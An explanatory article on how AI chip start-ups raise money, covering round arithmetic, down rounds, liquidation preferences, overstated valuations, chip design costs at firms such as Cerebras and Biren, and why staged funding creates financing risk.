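# Why AI hardware companies depend on large funding rounds, and how their valuations change between rounds

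## How funding rounds, valuations and down rounds work

Companies that design AI chips and laboratories that train AI models spend a great deal of money before they earn much from customers. Most raise that money by selling shares in funding rounds. A funding round is a sale of newly issued shares to investors at one negotiated price, and a company that lives on investors' money typically holds one every year or two. The investors are venture capital funds (which pool money to invest in young private companies), mutual funds, state-owned funds and strategic investors, which are suppliers, customers or competitors that invest partly for business reasons. After the earliest "seed" money, rounds are named Series A, Series B and so on.

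Private companies' shares do not trade on an exchange, so the share price from the last funding round usually sets the company's valuation until the next one. A start-up valued at $1 billion has that valuation because the price of its newest shares, multiplied by the total number of its shares, is $1 billion. This calculation is simpler than the contract terms attached to the new shares, which determine who gets the money if the company does badly.

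### The arithmetic of a round

For example, a company might have 80 million shares, all common (ordinary) shares held by its founders and staff. Investors agree to put in $200 million at a pre-money valuation of $800 million, which is the company's value before their cash arrives. Dividing $800 million by 80 million shares gives a price of $10 per share. At that price, $200 million buys 20 million new shares, so the company now has 100 million shares, the investors own 20% of it, and the post-money valuation is $1 billion.

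The founders and staff owned the whole company before the round and own 80% after it. This drop in a shareholder's percentage is called dilution. It does not necessarily make them poorer, because the company now has $200 million more in the bank.

Suppose the company spends $10 million a month. This gives it a runway of 20 months, which is how long its cash will last at that rate of spending. The chip is late, the cash is nearly gone, and the best offer for another $200 million comes at a pre-money valuation of $400 million. With 100 million existing shares, that is $4 a share, so the company must issue 50 million new shares. This is a down round, meaning that the share price is lower than in the previous round. The new investors get a third of the company for $200 million, when the same amount bought a fifth in the last round. If nothing else changes, the founders and staff drop from 80%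 to 53.3%, and the investors who paid $10 a share drop from 20% to 13.3%. In a flat round, where the price stays at $10, the founders and staff would have kept 66.7%.

### Anti-dilution clauses

Something else does change, though, because the $10 investors did not buy common shares. They bought preferred shares, which carry rights that common shares lack. Holders can convert them into common shares, at the start one for one, and an anti-dilution clause improves that rate if the company later sells shares more cheaply. The usual formula is a weighted average:

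new conversion price = old conversion price × (A + B) / (A + C)

Here A is the number of shares before the new round, B is the number the new investors would have received at the old price, and C is the number they actually received. In the example, the new conversion price is $10 × (100m + 20m) / (100m + 50m) = $8. The earlier investors paid $10 for each preferred share, so each now converts into 10/8 = 1.25 common shares, and their 20 million preferred shares convert into 25 million common shares.

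The new conversion price depends heavily on which shares A includes. Bennett, Dorsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Venture Capital 2025* that a "broad-based" clause also counts shares set aside for outstanding options. The narrow version that Gust describes counts only the shares that the protected series converts into, which reduces A from 100 million to 20 million and lowers the conversion price to $5.71. A full ratchet skips the averaging and resets the conversion price to the new share price, here $4, however few shares the company sells at that price.

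| Clause | Conversion price | Common shares for the $10 investors | Founders and staff | $10 investors | New investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.00 | 20m | 53.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Broad-based weighted average | $8.00 | 25m | 51.6% | 16.1% | 32.3% |
| Narrow-based weighted average | $5.71 | 35m | 48.5% | 21.2% | 30.3% |
| Full ratchet | $4.00 | 50m | 44.4% | 27.8% | 27.8% |

The last column is a little unrealistic. Investors who bargained for a third of the company will not usually settle for 27.8%, and they know from the old investors' contract that the adjustment is coming. So they count the old investors' extra shares in the pre-money total. This lowers the price the new investors pay per share, which triggers a larger adjustment. Once both effects are accounted for, the price with the broad-based clause is $3.79, and the founders and staff end up with 50.6%. With the full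 ratchet, the price falls to $2.50 and each of the three groups owns a third, so the founders and staff bear the dilution that protects both sets of investors.

Perhaps for that reason, full ratchets are very rare in ordinary American deals. Among the financings that the law firm Wilson Sonsini worked on, broad-based weighted averages appeared in 100% of deals in 2025, after rounding, and ratchets in no more than 1% in any year since 2021 (*The Entrepreneurs Report*, 2025). Venture contracts in general have also become more alike. Bartlett (2023), in *Standardization and Innovation in Venture Capital Contracting*, examined nearly 5,000 company charters from Series A rounds and found that use of one industry model charter rose from under 3% in 2004 to nearly 85% by 2022.

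### Who gets paid in a sale

Preferred shares also come with a liquidation preference, the amount their holders receive before common shareholders if the company is sold or closes down. It usually equals the amount they invested. After the two rounds above, the preferences total $400 million.

Now a buyer offers $300 million. If the two groups of investors rank equally ("pari passu" in the contracts), they split the money in proportion to what they put in, so each group gets $150 million. If the newest investors rank first, they take their full $200 million and the $10 investors take the remaining $100 million. The founders and staff, who hold just over half the company, get nothing either way.

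A sale at $600 million is more instructive, since that is exactly the post-money valuation of the down round. Each investor can either take the preference or convert and share in the proceeds as a common shareholder. Converting pays for the new investors only if a common share fetches more than $4, and for the $10 investors only above $8. At $600 million neither group converts. They take their $400 million, and the 80 million common shares divide the other $200 million, or $2.50 a share. The new investors start converting when the sale price passes $720 million and the $10 investors when it passes $1.24 billion. (All this assumes non-participating shares, which Wilson Sonsini found in 95% of its 2025 deals. Participating shares collect the preference *and* a share of what remains, and if both groups held them the common shareholders' $200 million would fall to about $103 million.)

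### What a headline valuation measures

So a company can sell for its full headline valuation, and its staff can still receive much less per share than the headline price. This happens because the valuation treats all shares as equally valuable. In the first round, investors paid $200 million for 20 million shares that came with a right to their money back. The $1 billion valuation applies the same $10 price to the other 80 million shares, which have no such right, even though nobody offered $1 billion for the company.

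The standard estimate of this error comes from Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, who studied 135 US "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They found that reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value, and more than 100% above it in 14 cases. Common shares were overvalued by 56% when measured against the price of the newest preferred shares. After the correction, 65 of the 135 companies were no longer unicorns.

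Their method runs backwards from the price of the round. Investors pay an amount I for new shares, and the contract fixes what those shares will return for every value X at which the company might eventually exit. For plain convertible preferred shares bought at post-money valuation P, with no other preferred shares in the company, the return in a sale is

max{ (I/P) × X, min(I, X) }

or in words, the investors' percentage of the proceeds or their money back, whichever is more, with the money back limited to what there is. Gornall and Strebulaev let X vary over a very wide range, with annual volatility of 90% and an average of four years to exit. They then solved for the company value today at which the discounted average return equals I. Public-market investors price options in much the same way. The terms themselves came from certificates of incorporation, the charters that companies file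 with the state, which a team of lawyers and law students read and coded.

In the fuller 2017 working paper, where the average overstatement was still 50%, Gornall and Strebulaev give the example of a company that raises $100 million on ordinary terms at a headline valuation of $1 billion. Its fair value is $771 million, so even a plain money-back preference makes the headline valuation 30% too high. If the company promises the new investors twice their money back, the overstatement rises to 94%. If it instead raises $400 million on ordinary terms at the same valuation, the overstatement falls to 14%, because the investors have paid for a large part of that valuation. For companies that need a lot of capital, this means a headline valuation from a large round is more reliable than one from a small round on the same terms.

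The payments company Square provided something close to a natural test of the model. In October 2014 it sold shares at $15.46, for a headline valuation of $6 billion, and promised the buyers at least $18.56 worth of stock per share if it went public. Its fair value under the model was $2.2 billion. Thirteen months later Square listed at $9 a share, which valued it at $2.66 billion before the money raised in the listing. Because of the earlier promise, known as a ratchet, it had to give those investors $93 million of extra shares.

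The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on the model's assumptions. "Fair value" here means the value consistent with what the newest investors paid, so if they overpaid, or paid partly to secure a supplier, the fair value estimate is too high. Gornall and Strebulaev also assume that preferred shareholders with a right to refuse conversion will block a stock market listing that hurts them. Without that assumption, the median overstatement drops from 37% to 27%.

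The more serious correction came from the same two economists. Their original model assumed that later rounds would leave current investors neither better nor worse off. *A Valuation Model of Venture Capital-Backed Companies with Multiple Financing Rounds* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2021) dropped that assumption and covered 19,000 companies. The newest preferred shares were still worth 56% more than common shares on average, but later rounds took away much of the value of unusually strong preferences. This happens because, as in the running example, investors who rank first today rank second once the next investors demand first place. According to a later abstract of that work, posted with *Call For Papers for Fall 2023, deadline 8/25* (2023), the average overstatement is 39%, and ignoring future rounds more than doubles the apparent effect of liquidation preferences. The highest figures in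 the first paper, which belong to companies with the most generous terms, are therefore probably too high, although the later work still finds that valuations are overstated on average.

A separate study supports this finding. In *Do Investors Overvalue Startups?*, Agarwal, Barber and colleagues (2023) used their own option-pricing model to check the values that mutual funds report for their older, lower-ranking start-up shares. The funds valued these shares 43% above the model's estimate, close to the price of the newest shares. Those values would be right only if the companies' annual volatility were above 300%, or if the funds had to wait more than 15 years for an exit. The gap narrowed after a down round, when it became harder to assume that every company would list successfully.

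Headline valuations also become outdated. The average US unicorn last raised money more than two and a half years ago, according to PitchBook's *2025 Annual US VC Valuations and Returns Report*. At the end of 2025, the last reported valuations of all US unicorns totaled $4.7 trillion, while PitchBook estimated their current value at $4.4 trillion. Outdated valuations can also be too low. In 2021, when prices were rising, PitchBook's estimate was $2.3 trillion and the reported total was $1.9 trillion. By 2023, the estimate was well below the reported total.

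Some recent rounds have had more than one price. In March 2026 Starcloud, which plans data centres in space, announced that it had raised $170 million at a $1.1 billion valuation. Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream* reports that the venture firm Benchmark had bought the first part of the round days earlier at a $250 million valuation. Temkin's *Why AI Startups Are Selling the Same Equity at Two Different Prices* describes a similar deal at Aaru, where the lead investor put in most of its money at a $450 million valuation and a smaller part at $1 billion. It is unclear how common these deals are. One investor told Newcomer that about a quarter of the deals he had recently seen worked this way, while Foley & Lardner's *The Art of the Two-Step* cites data from Carta, a company that keeps share registers for start-ups, which counted only 20 over six to twelve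 months.

### Why founders avoid a down round, and what they accept instead

Founders fight for a high headline valuation, even though it means little, partly because of how they pay staff. Start-up employees take much of their compensation as options, the right to buy common shares later at a fixed "strike" price. Many of Square's options from around the $15.46 round had a strike price of $9.11. Employees who subtracted the strike price from the round price thought each option was worth more than $6, but it was worth $2.85 under Gornall and Strebulaev's model. At the $9 listing price, exercising one would have lost money. In a down round, employees learn sooner that their options are worth less than they thought, while the company still needs its engineers to stay.

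A down round also makes replacements harder to hire. A high valuation gives a start-up credibility and helps it recruit (Fortune, 2017), and customers also treat it as a signal, according to Foley & Lardner. A lower valuation has the opposite effect. Outsiders cannot see a private company's accounts but know that its investors can, so they take a price cut as bad news.

Founders therefore often prefer to keep the share price up and accept worse terms. The company that could raise $200 million at $4 a share might be offered the same sum at $10 by another investor, who asks in return to receive twice its money back in a sale before anyone else is paid. The company issues only 20 million shares and can announce a post-money valuation of $1.2 billion, higher than its last one. But in a $600 million sale, the new investor takes $400 million, the earlier investors take $200 million, and the common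 shareholders, who would have received $200 million after the down round, get nothing. In a $3 billion sale, all the investors convert to common shares, and the founders and staff get $2 billion, compared with about $1.55 billion after the down round. Accepting these terms is a bet that the company will succeed, and the staff whose options depend on it may never have seen them.

SpaceX made a deal of this kind in August 2008, after failed launches and during a financial crisis. It sold shares at $3.88, up from $3.00 the year before, and promised the buyers that if the company were sold, they would get twice their money back before other shareholders received anything. The headline valuation rose 36%, but Gornall and Strebulaev estimated with their model that the company's fair value fell 67%. Their later work suggests that this estimate overstates the fall. They do not accuse SpaceX of using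 the terms to make its valuation look higher, and frightened investors could have demanded the same terms.

A company that accepts a lower price may still have to accept the harsher terms. In Wilson Sonsini's 2025 deals at Series B and later, new investors ranked ahead of existing ones (a "senior preference") in 46% of down rounds and only 12% of up rounds. In addition, 42% of the down rounds had a "pay-to-play" clause, which strips existing investors of some or all of their preferred rights if they do not put in their share of the new money. In the most extreme case, a "cram-down", the price is so low that the round nearly wipes out holders who do not take part. The Information reported that the motor maker Turntide was preparing one that would cut its valuation by more than 80%. These terms soften when money is plentiful. Wilson Sonsini's *The Entrepreneurs Report* (2026) found senior preferences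 in just 16% of rounds at Series B and later in the first half of 2026, and too few down rounds to analyse.

A company can also put off having outside investors set its price. In an inside round, only existing investors buy shares. This is quick and private, but without an outside buyer the price is weak evidence of the company's value. Investors may also split a round into tranches, parts that they pay at later dates or when the company reaches a milestone. The NVCA's *Model Legal Documents*, the American venture capital association's standard contracts, now include terms for this. A company can also take a bridge loan, a small, short-term loan meant to keep it running until a round or a sale closes. Bridge loans to start-ups are usually convertible notes, which turn into shares at the next round, most often at a discount to the price other investors pay. The median note of this kind in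 Wilson Sonsini's deals raised $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, which the company in the example, spending $10 million a month, would use up in six days.

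## What an AI chip company must pay for before it has revenue

Spending $10 million a month is modest for a company that designs AI chips for data centres. Cerebras, an American company whose chip is the size of a dinner plate, started in 2016 and had no revenue until 2019. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Cerebras (2026) reported research and development costs that averaged $13 million a month in 2024 and $20 million a month in 2025. Biren, a Chinese company that makes graphics processors (GPUs, the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI), started in 2019. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists revenue of RMB499,000 for all of 2022, or about $70,000 at 7.2 yuan to the dollar.

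Both companies design chips and pay a foundry, usually Taiwan's TSMC, to manufacture them instead of owning a factory. A factory for TSMC's newest "2nm" generation costs about $28 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*. (Names such as 2nm, 3nm and 7nm refer to generations of manufacturing process, and smaller numbers are newer.) Even without a factory, a chip company spends hundreds of millions of dollars before its first sale.

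### From design to a working chip

The engineers first decide how the chip will divide its work between computing units and memory. They then describe the circuits in code and turn that code into a physical layout, using specialised design software. For standard functions, such as connecting to memory, they usually license finished circuit blocks from other companies. By the end of 2025 Biren had paid RMB132 million for design software and RMB124 million for circuit licences, about $36 million in total, and had written off nearly a third of the licences' cost. Its research and development costs in 2025 alone were RMB1.48 billion, about $205 million. Much of this kind of spending goes on people. Biren has 842 employees, and Cerebras attributed most of the 2025 rise in its research costs to a larger staff.

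Before manufacturing, engineers simulate the design to find errors. This takes about half of a typical project's time, according to Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people in the industry, most of whose projects were late. The fastest recent design is probably OpenAI's, which the company says took nine months from initial design to tape-out, with help from the chip company Broadcom and OpenAI's own AI models. OpenAI believes that no advanced chip of this type has been quicker. A start-up without a partner like Broadcom will probably need longer.

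At tape-out, the company sends its finished design to the foundry. The foundry then makes masks, the patterned plates used to print each layer of circuitry onto a silicon wafer. OODA Loop's *OpenAI set to finalize first custom chip design this year* repeats a Reuters estimate from February 2025 that a typical tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars. The chip arrives about six months later, unless the customer pays substantially more for faster production.

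The first chips usually have faults. Only 5% of the chip designers in the Siemens survey reported that their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. The rate was 24% in 2022 and 32% in 2020, according to Flaherty in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*. These figures call for caution because Siemens EDA sells software for finding design errors and its survey covers many kinds of chip. It also changed how it recruits participants between 2022 and 2024, so only the latest drop compares surveys that recruited the same way. Even if the true rate were 25%, a company would still have to budget for a second attempt, known as a respin.

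Each respin needs at least some new masks, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and getting everything right can take a long time. Intel's Ice Lake server processor first ran in December 2018 and went on sale in April 2021, after many respins.

A respin would cost the company from the earlier example more than it has left. That company has just raised $200 million and spends $10 million a month. Suppose it designs its chip in nine months, as OpenAI did, and pays $30 million for a tape-out on top of its monthly costs. It has then spent $120 million, and when the chips arrive six months later it has $20 million left, enough for two months. A second attempt at the same price and speed would cost $90 million, or somewhat less if the engineers could keep most of the masks. Monthly costs make up $60 million of that, so a delay is expensive even if the foundry charges nothing for it.

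A company with a working chip must still pay for the hardware and software that turn it into a product. Most AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is faster and more expensive than ordinary memory and normally sits in the same package as the processor. Cerebras puts its memory on the chip itself, but it still has to buy servers, network switches and cooling units. The company also needs a compiler, the software that translates an AI model into instructions for the chip. Customers' existing models mostly run on Nvidia's chips, so without good software a faster chip is of little use to them. The software work continues after launch, because a change in how AI companies design their models can require new software.

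Finally, customers want to test the machine. Cerebras told investors that its products generally require "a lengthy customer education, evaluation, and approval process", and that it can spend heavily on potential customers who never buy.

### What the published totals include

The most widely repeated estimate of chip design costs is $725 million for a 2nm chip, from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). According to Shilov's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*, this includes about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, the search for design errors. The estimate assumes a fairly large chip and a company that develops everything from scratch. Few companies fit that description. Shilov points out that start-ups license whatever they can and usually build something smaller, while large companies reuse what they already have.

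Reports that repeated the number left out much of that explanation. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) puts the cost of a single 2nm chip at $725 million "from project kickoff to final output", citing the Commercial Times, a Taiwanese newspaper. TechNode (2025), citing the same newspaper, gives $725 million as the cost of bringing the 2nm manufacturing process to mass production. TechNode's version cannot be right if one factory costs $28 billion.

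For older processes, IBS estimated that designing a chip costs at most $590 million at 3nm, $416 million at 5nm, $217 million at 7nm and about $40 million at 28nm, according to ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes*. An earlier IBS estimate for 3nm was $650 million, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Making Chips At 3nm And Beyond*. SemiAnalysis worked with several start-ups that built 7nm chips for $50 million to $75 million, including all their software, design and tape-out costs. That is roughly a quarter to a third of IBS's 7nm estimate, but the start-up figures are several years old and costs vary widely with the type of chip.

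More recent estimates for large AI chips are closer to the IBS totals. According to Kowatek's *OpenAI's secret weapon against Nvidia dependence takes shape*, industry experts told Reuters that one version of a chip like OpenAI's could cost as much as $500 million to design, and that the software and hardware around it could double that. Goldman (2026), in *Normal Computing raises $50M from Samsung Catalyst*, puts the cost at more than $500 million before any units ship. She gives no source, and her article is about a company that sells software to make chip design cheaper.

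| Estimate | Who produced it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of millions of dollars | Reuters | One tape-out |
| $50m–$75m | SemiAnalysis | A start-up's whole 7nm chip, with software |
| Up to $217m | IBS | A 7nm chip design |
| Up to $500m | Experts interviewed by Reuters | Designing one version of a large AI chip |
| Up to about $1bn | The same experts | The chip plus its software and surrounding hardware |
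| $725m | IBS | A large 2nm chip and its software, with nothing reused |

Audited company accounts are a useful check, but they do not show the cost of a single chip. Cerebras spent $158 million on research and development in 2024 and $243 million in 2025, including salaries, tape-outs, mask sets, prototype parts, system testing and some data centre costs. About $74 million of the two-year total was share-based pay, which uses no cash. Biren spent RMB1.02 billion on research and development in 2022 and RMB886 million in 2023, according to Longport. Adding the 2024 and 2025 figures from its annual report brings the four-year total to RMB4.2 billion, or about $580 million. In that time Biren brought one family of chips to volume production and worked on the next.

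Half a billion dollars is a plausible cost for several years of work on large AI chips, but it is far too high for one tape-out. A start-up that designs a smaller chip and uses many licensed circuits can spend much less.

### Why the spending is hard to cut

A chip company has to pay for nearly everything on the list before it knows whether the chip works or whether anyone wants it. With half a design it has nothing to sell, and it cannot save money by making only half of the masks. A software company that runs short of money can release a simpler product and charge for it.

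Biren's accounts show how little room an AI chip company has to cut research costs. Its research spending fell by 19% between 2022 and 2024 but never dropped below RMB827 million a year, and over those three years it came to more than six times revenue (Caixin Global, 2025). Research spending then rose by 78% in 2025 as Biren spent more on its next generation of chips. Most of the increase came in the second half of the year, when Biren spent just over RMB900 million, up from RMB572 million in the first half. An investor looking only at the 2024 accounts would have badly underestimated how much cash the company was about to need.

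Delay raises a start-up's costs and makes its chip less valuable. Nvidia releases a new generation of data centre chips every year or two. If a start-up designs a chip to be twice as fast as Nvidia's current best but releases it 18 months late, customers will compare it with Nvidia's next chip, and it may have lost its advantage. The start-up will have paid salaries for an extra 18 months and may have to charge less for each chip.

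Even OpenAI has had to wait for its own chip. In February 2025 Reuters reported that the company would finish its first design within months and aimed for mass production in 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), Broadcom expects the first chips to be in commercial use by the end of 2026, and OpenAI expects large volumes in 2027. OpenAI can wait because it has other sources of money and will use the chips itself, but a start-up with two months of cash would run out of money first.

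### The second wave of costs

Once the chip works, the company needs money to make it in quantity. Wafers take a long time to manufacture, so Cerebras has to estimate demand and order them well before it can be sure of the revenue. It also has to allow for some of the foundry's output being unusable. TSMC's 2nm wafers reportedly cost $30,000 each, so 1,000 would cost $30 million before packaging, memory or servers. A supplier that doubts a young company's credit may also want a deposit.

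Paying on time does not guarantee supply. TSMC is the only foundry that makes Cerebras's processor, and Cerebras's suppliers generally have not made long-term commitments to reserve capacity for it. Cerebras buys through individual purchase orders and has warned investors that larger, better-financed customers could persuade suppliers to put their orders first. LaPedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, describes acute shortages of 3nm capacity as AI chips moved to that process between late 2025 and 2026, along with a shortfall in advanced packaging.

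Inventory can tie up a large amount of money compared with sales. Cerebras's inventory grew by $145 million in 2024, when its revenue was $290 million. Biren ended 2025 with inventories of RMB949 million, about twice the cost of producing everything it sold that year. Its customers also owed it RMB532 million, and by the end of March it had collected only 57% of that. Growing sales can therefore leave a hardware company short of cash, because it pays for the next batch of machines before customers have paid for the last one.

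Companies that rent out their chips have to spend even more, because they buy the machines and earn the money back slowly. Cerebras began offering inference (running trained AI models) as a cloud service in August 2024. Its purchases of property and equipment, mainly systems for its cloud business, rose from $23 million that year to $383 million in 2025, well above its research and development costs. At the end of 2025 it also owed $319 million in future rent, mostly on leases for data centres and offices. Data centre owners have also asked it for prepayments and financial guarantees. The leases generally run longer than customers' contracts, so if customers leave, Cerebras still has to pay for the space.

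### Why banks lend little at this stage

A bank that lends $100 million gets back at most $100 million plus interest, however successful the borrower becomes. If 30% of chip companies failed within a year and left nothing for the bank to recover, it would have to charge about 43% interest to break even, because the surviving 70% would have to cover the losses. A shareholder can accept the same risk because the shares might be worth ten times their purchase price if the company succeeds.

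A chip start-up has little collateral to secure a loan. Its masks are useful only for making its own chip, and an unfinished design is hard to sell without the engineers who understand it. Unsold chips also lose value quickly when a competitor releases a better chip.

Bank credit does become available later. Biren had no bank loans at the end of 2024. A year later it had borrowed RMB200 million at 2.27% interest, but by then its revenue had tripled, it was about to list in Hong Kong, and it held 14 times that amount in cash and other liquid assets. In April 2026, a month before its own listing, Cerebras arranged a credit line of up to $250 million. At first it could use the line only for bank guarantees to data centre landlords and developers, and it had to put up cash as security. The limit was to rise to $850 million, for general use, once Cerebras had listed and met financial conditions.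 Before arranging the credit line, Cerebras had relied mainly on selling preferred shares and on payments from customers, some in advance.

### Cheaper routes

A company can avoid most of these costs by licensing its design and letting other companies manufacture it. Oxmiq, founded by the chip architect Raja Koduri, licenses a GPU design. It had raised only $60 million in total by July 2026, including a $35 million Series A (Dina, 2026, *Raja Koduri's Oxmiq raises $35m to rent out AI chip design*). The licensee pays for the masks, wafers and inventory, but it also keeps the revenue from selling the chips, which may be why some design specialists eventually make their own. One of them, Semidynamics, taped out a 3nm chip in December 2025 and now plans to sell boards and whole racks, according to SemiWiki's *Semidynamics Unveils TSMC N3 AI Inference Silicon*.

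A company can also use an older manufacturing process. IBS estimates that a 28nm design costs less than a tenth as much as a 3nm one, but a 28nm chip would struggle to compete in a data centre, where speed and electricity use matter. Staying one generation behind is more realistic. When Cerebras listed in May 2026, its current chip used TSMC's 5nm process, for which IBS's maximum estimate is about 30% lower than for 3nm. Cerebras gets its speed largely from the chip's enormous size, which keeps data from having to travel between separate chips, but it had to pay for years of work on how to power, cool and package something so large.

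A company gives up no shares when it takes a government grant. Axelera, a Dutch company that began with chips for cameras, robots and drones, has an EU grant of up to €61.6 million for a data centre chip called Titania. But grants on this scale supplement funding rounds rather than replace them. Axelera had raised more than $450 million in equity, debt and grants by February 2026. In November it was in talks to raise another $400 million and was also seeking hundreds of millions of dollars in further EU grants, according to *Dutch chipmaker Axelera reportedly in talks to raise another $400M* (Dina, 2026).

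## Why investors pay in stages, and why the next round may fail

Venture investors usually fund a chip company in stages, looking at the results of each stage before deciding whether to pay for the next, instead of giving it half a billion dollars at the start. Funding in stages saves them a lot of money when a project fails early, but the company has to find willing investors several times, in markets that may have changed since the last round.

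### What investors gain by waiting

A hypothetical chip project has three stages. The prototype costs $50 million and has a 50% chance of working. Taping out the full chip and getting it to run customers' software costs $150 million and also has a 50% chance of success. Volume production costs $300 million and has an 80% chance of success. If it succeeds, the company is worth $4 billion. If any stage fails, the company is worth nothing. The example ignores discounting, so a dollar in five years counts as much as a dollar today.

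The whole project succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the expected payoff is $800 million. If investors commit all $500 million at the start, and the company spends it even if an early stage fails, the project is worth $300 million. If they pay in stages and stop when one fails, they always pay the first $50 million, but they pay the $150 million only half the time and the $300 million only a quarter of the time. This lowers the expected cost to $50m + $75m + $75m = $200 million and raises the project's value by $300 million, to $600 million.

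Founders gain from staging too. If investors compete until they just break even, a single $500 million round buys 62.5% of the company. Raising the same amount in three rounds gives investors only 25% in total, because most of the money arrives after the riskiest work has succeeded. The company is worth $600 million before the first round, $1.3 billion before the second and $2.9 billion before the third. Half of the projects fail at each of the first two stages, so the survivors have to double in value for investors to break even. A company whose valuation stays flat after a successful tape-out has therefore probably had bad news about something else.

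Investors also stage their payments because founders often want to continue a project after evidence suggests it will fail. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, tested this explanation on a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. Investors checked on companies more often in industries with few tangible assets, heavy research spending and high market values relative to book value. They concentrated their investments in early-stage and high-technology companies, which outsiders know least about, and kept the option to stop funding companies that were unlikely to go public. These findings fit the explanation, but comparing industries cannot show how much money investors saved by being able to stop funding.

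By this logic, investors should fund AI chip companies in small, frequent rounds because these companies spend heavily on research. But investors learn almost nothing from a half-finished tape-out, which limits how small a round can be. *Flexibility Versus Agency* (Roth, 2018) points out that money up front can also make the work cheaper. For example, a chip company with cash in hand can hire its software team before the chip arrives, instead of losing months afterwards.

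### When the next round is uncertain

The $600 million figure assumes that a company that passes a stage can always raise the next round. Suppose instead that each later round is available only 70% of the time, however good the results are, and that a company that cannot raise it is worth nothing. The value of the project can then be worked out backwards:

- Before the third round: 0.8 × $4bn − $300m = $2.9bn
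- Before the second round: 0.5 × 0.7 × $2.9bn − $150m = $865m
- Before the first round: 0.5 × 0.7 × $865m − $50m = about $253m

This is less than the $300 million from committing everything at the start, so one large round is now better than three stages. The switch happens when the availability of later rounds drops below about 75%. There are also plans in between:

| Rounds | Value if later rounds are always available | Value if each is available 70% of the time |
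|---|---|---|
| $50m, $150m, $300m | $600m | $253m |
| $200m, $300m | $525m | $308m |
| $50m, $450m | $525m | $353m |
| $500m | $300m | $300m |

When future funding is uncertain, the best plan is a cheap prototype test followed by one very large round. Investors can still stop after the test, before most of the money is spent, and the company has to go back to them only once. This is one reason a hardware company might go straight from a modest first round to a very large one.

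A better contract could in principle recover the full $600 million. Investors would promise all the money at the start, but the promise would lapse if the project failed. Rounds paid in tranches are an attempt at this, but they only partly work, as *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) explains. Such contracts rarely cover more than one future financing, and success is hard to define in advance for a novel project. A court may also be unable to tell whether investors stopped paying because the project had failed or because they had become nervous.

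Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf use the term *financing risk* for the danger that a healthy company cannot raise its next round. Investors worry about it too. In October 2008, Douglas Leone, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia, told a colleague by email that any company with less than a year's cash was in trouble.

### Why investors can all withdraw at once

It is surprisingly hard to explain why a good company would have only a 70% chance of raising its next round. In the example, a company that reaches the third round offers an expected gain of $2.9 billion on a $300 million investment. That gain doesn't depend on later investors, so a rational investor should accept. Investors in the second round can foresee this, so they should accept too.

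Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf prove a more general version of this point. If fear that the next round won't happen affects only later payoffs, a company can keep offering a larger share of itself until an investor accepts. Withdrawing is rational for investors only if the fear also lowers what the project can earn now. In the model, this happens when another company wants to buy the start-up, because the buyer can offer less if the start-up has no other source of money. Losing staff or having customers delay their orders would do similar damage, and customers who need years of support for a chip have good reason to delay.

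In the example Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf use for their graphs, each attempt at the project costs 100. The project then has a 50% chance of finding a buyer, a 20% chance of failing, and a 30% chance of needing another 100 to try again. A buyer pays 300 when the funding market is good and 100 when it is bad. The market has an 80% chance of staying the same from one period to the next, and investors discount at 10% per period.

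The project would be worth 50 if investors always funded it, so it is sound. In a good market that might turn bad, it is still worth about 23, and investors fund it. In a bad market, a buyer would pay on average 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 100 = 140, and there is only a 50% chance that a buyer appears. An investor would pay 100 now for an expected 70 next period, plus a small chance that the market recovers in time for another attempt. The project is then worth about −35, so investors refuse to fund it.

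Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning no investor would do better by acting differently if the others didn't. The technology is also the same in both. In the good outcome, investors fund the company because they expect others to fund it later. In the bad one, they refuse because they expect others to refuse, buyers bid low for that reason, and refusing turns out to be the correct decision.

Companies that are neither strong enough to raise money in either market nor too weak to raise it at all can raise it in only one of them. This middle range widens as each attempt becomes more expensive. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf note that this is consistent with biotechnology and clean-energy investors worrying more about financing risk than consumer internet investors did. AI chip companies have costs more like those of biotechnology companies than those of consumer internet companies.

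The problem is worse for new technologies because funding them in full at the start risks wasting more money. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare a coal power plant with a refinery for a new biofuel. Investors can fund the whole coal plant at the start because they know it will work. The refinery needs a pilot plant first, and funding everything before the pilot would waste too much money if the pilot failed. Its developers therefore have to go back to investors after each test, whatever the market is like by then.

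A rich investor does not solve this problem unless it can commit in advance to keep paying. When the market turns bad, the money already spent is gone, and the next 100 is as poor an investment for a rich fund as for a small one. The exception is an investor with enough money never to need other investors. At a 10% discount rate, that investor would need ten times the cost of each period, or $1.2 billion for a company that spends $120 million a year.

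### Tests of the theory

Financing risk is hard to measure because nobody can see what a closed company would have done with more money. The cleanest evidence comes from a study by Townsend, reviewed in *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021). After internet shares fell, venture firms that had invested heavily in information technology during the dot-com bubble were more likely to stop funding their other companies, such as those in biotechnology, even though the fall did not affect how well those companies' drugs worked. So companies can lose funding because of their investors' losses elsewhere, although the study does not show that investors withdraw because they expect others to.

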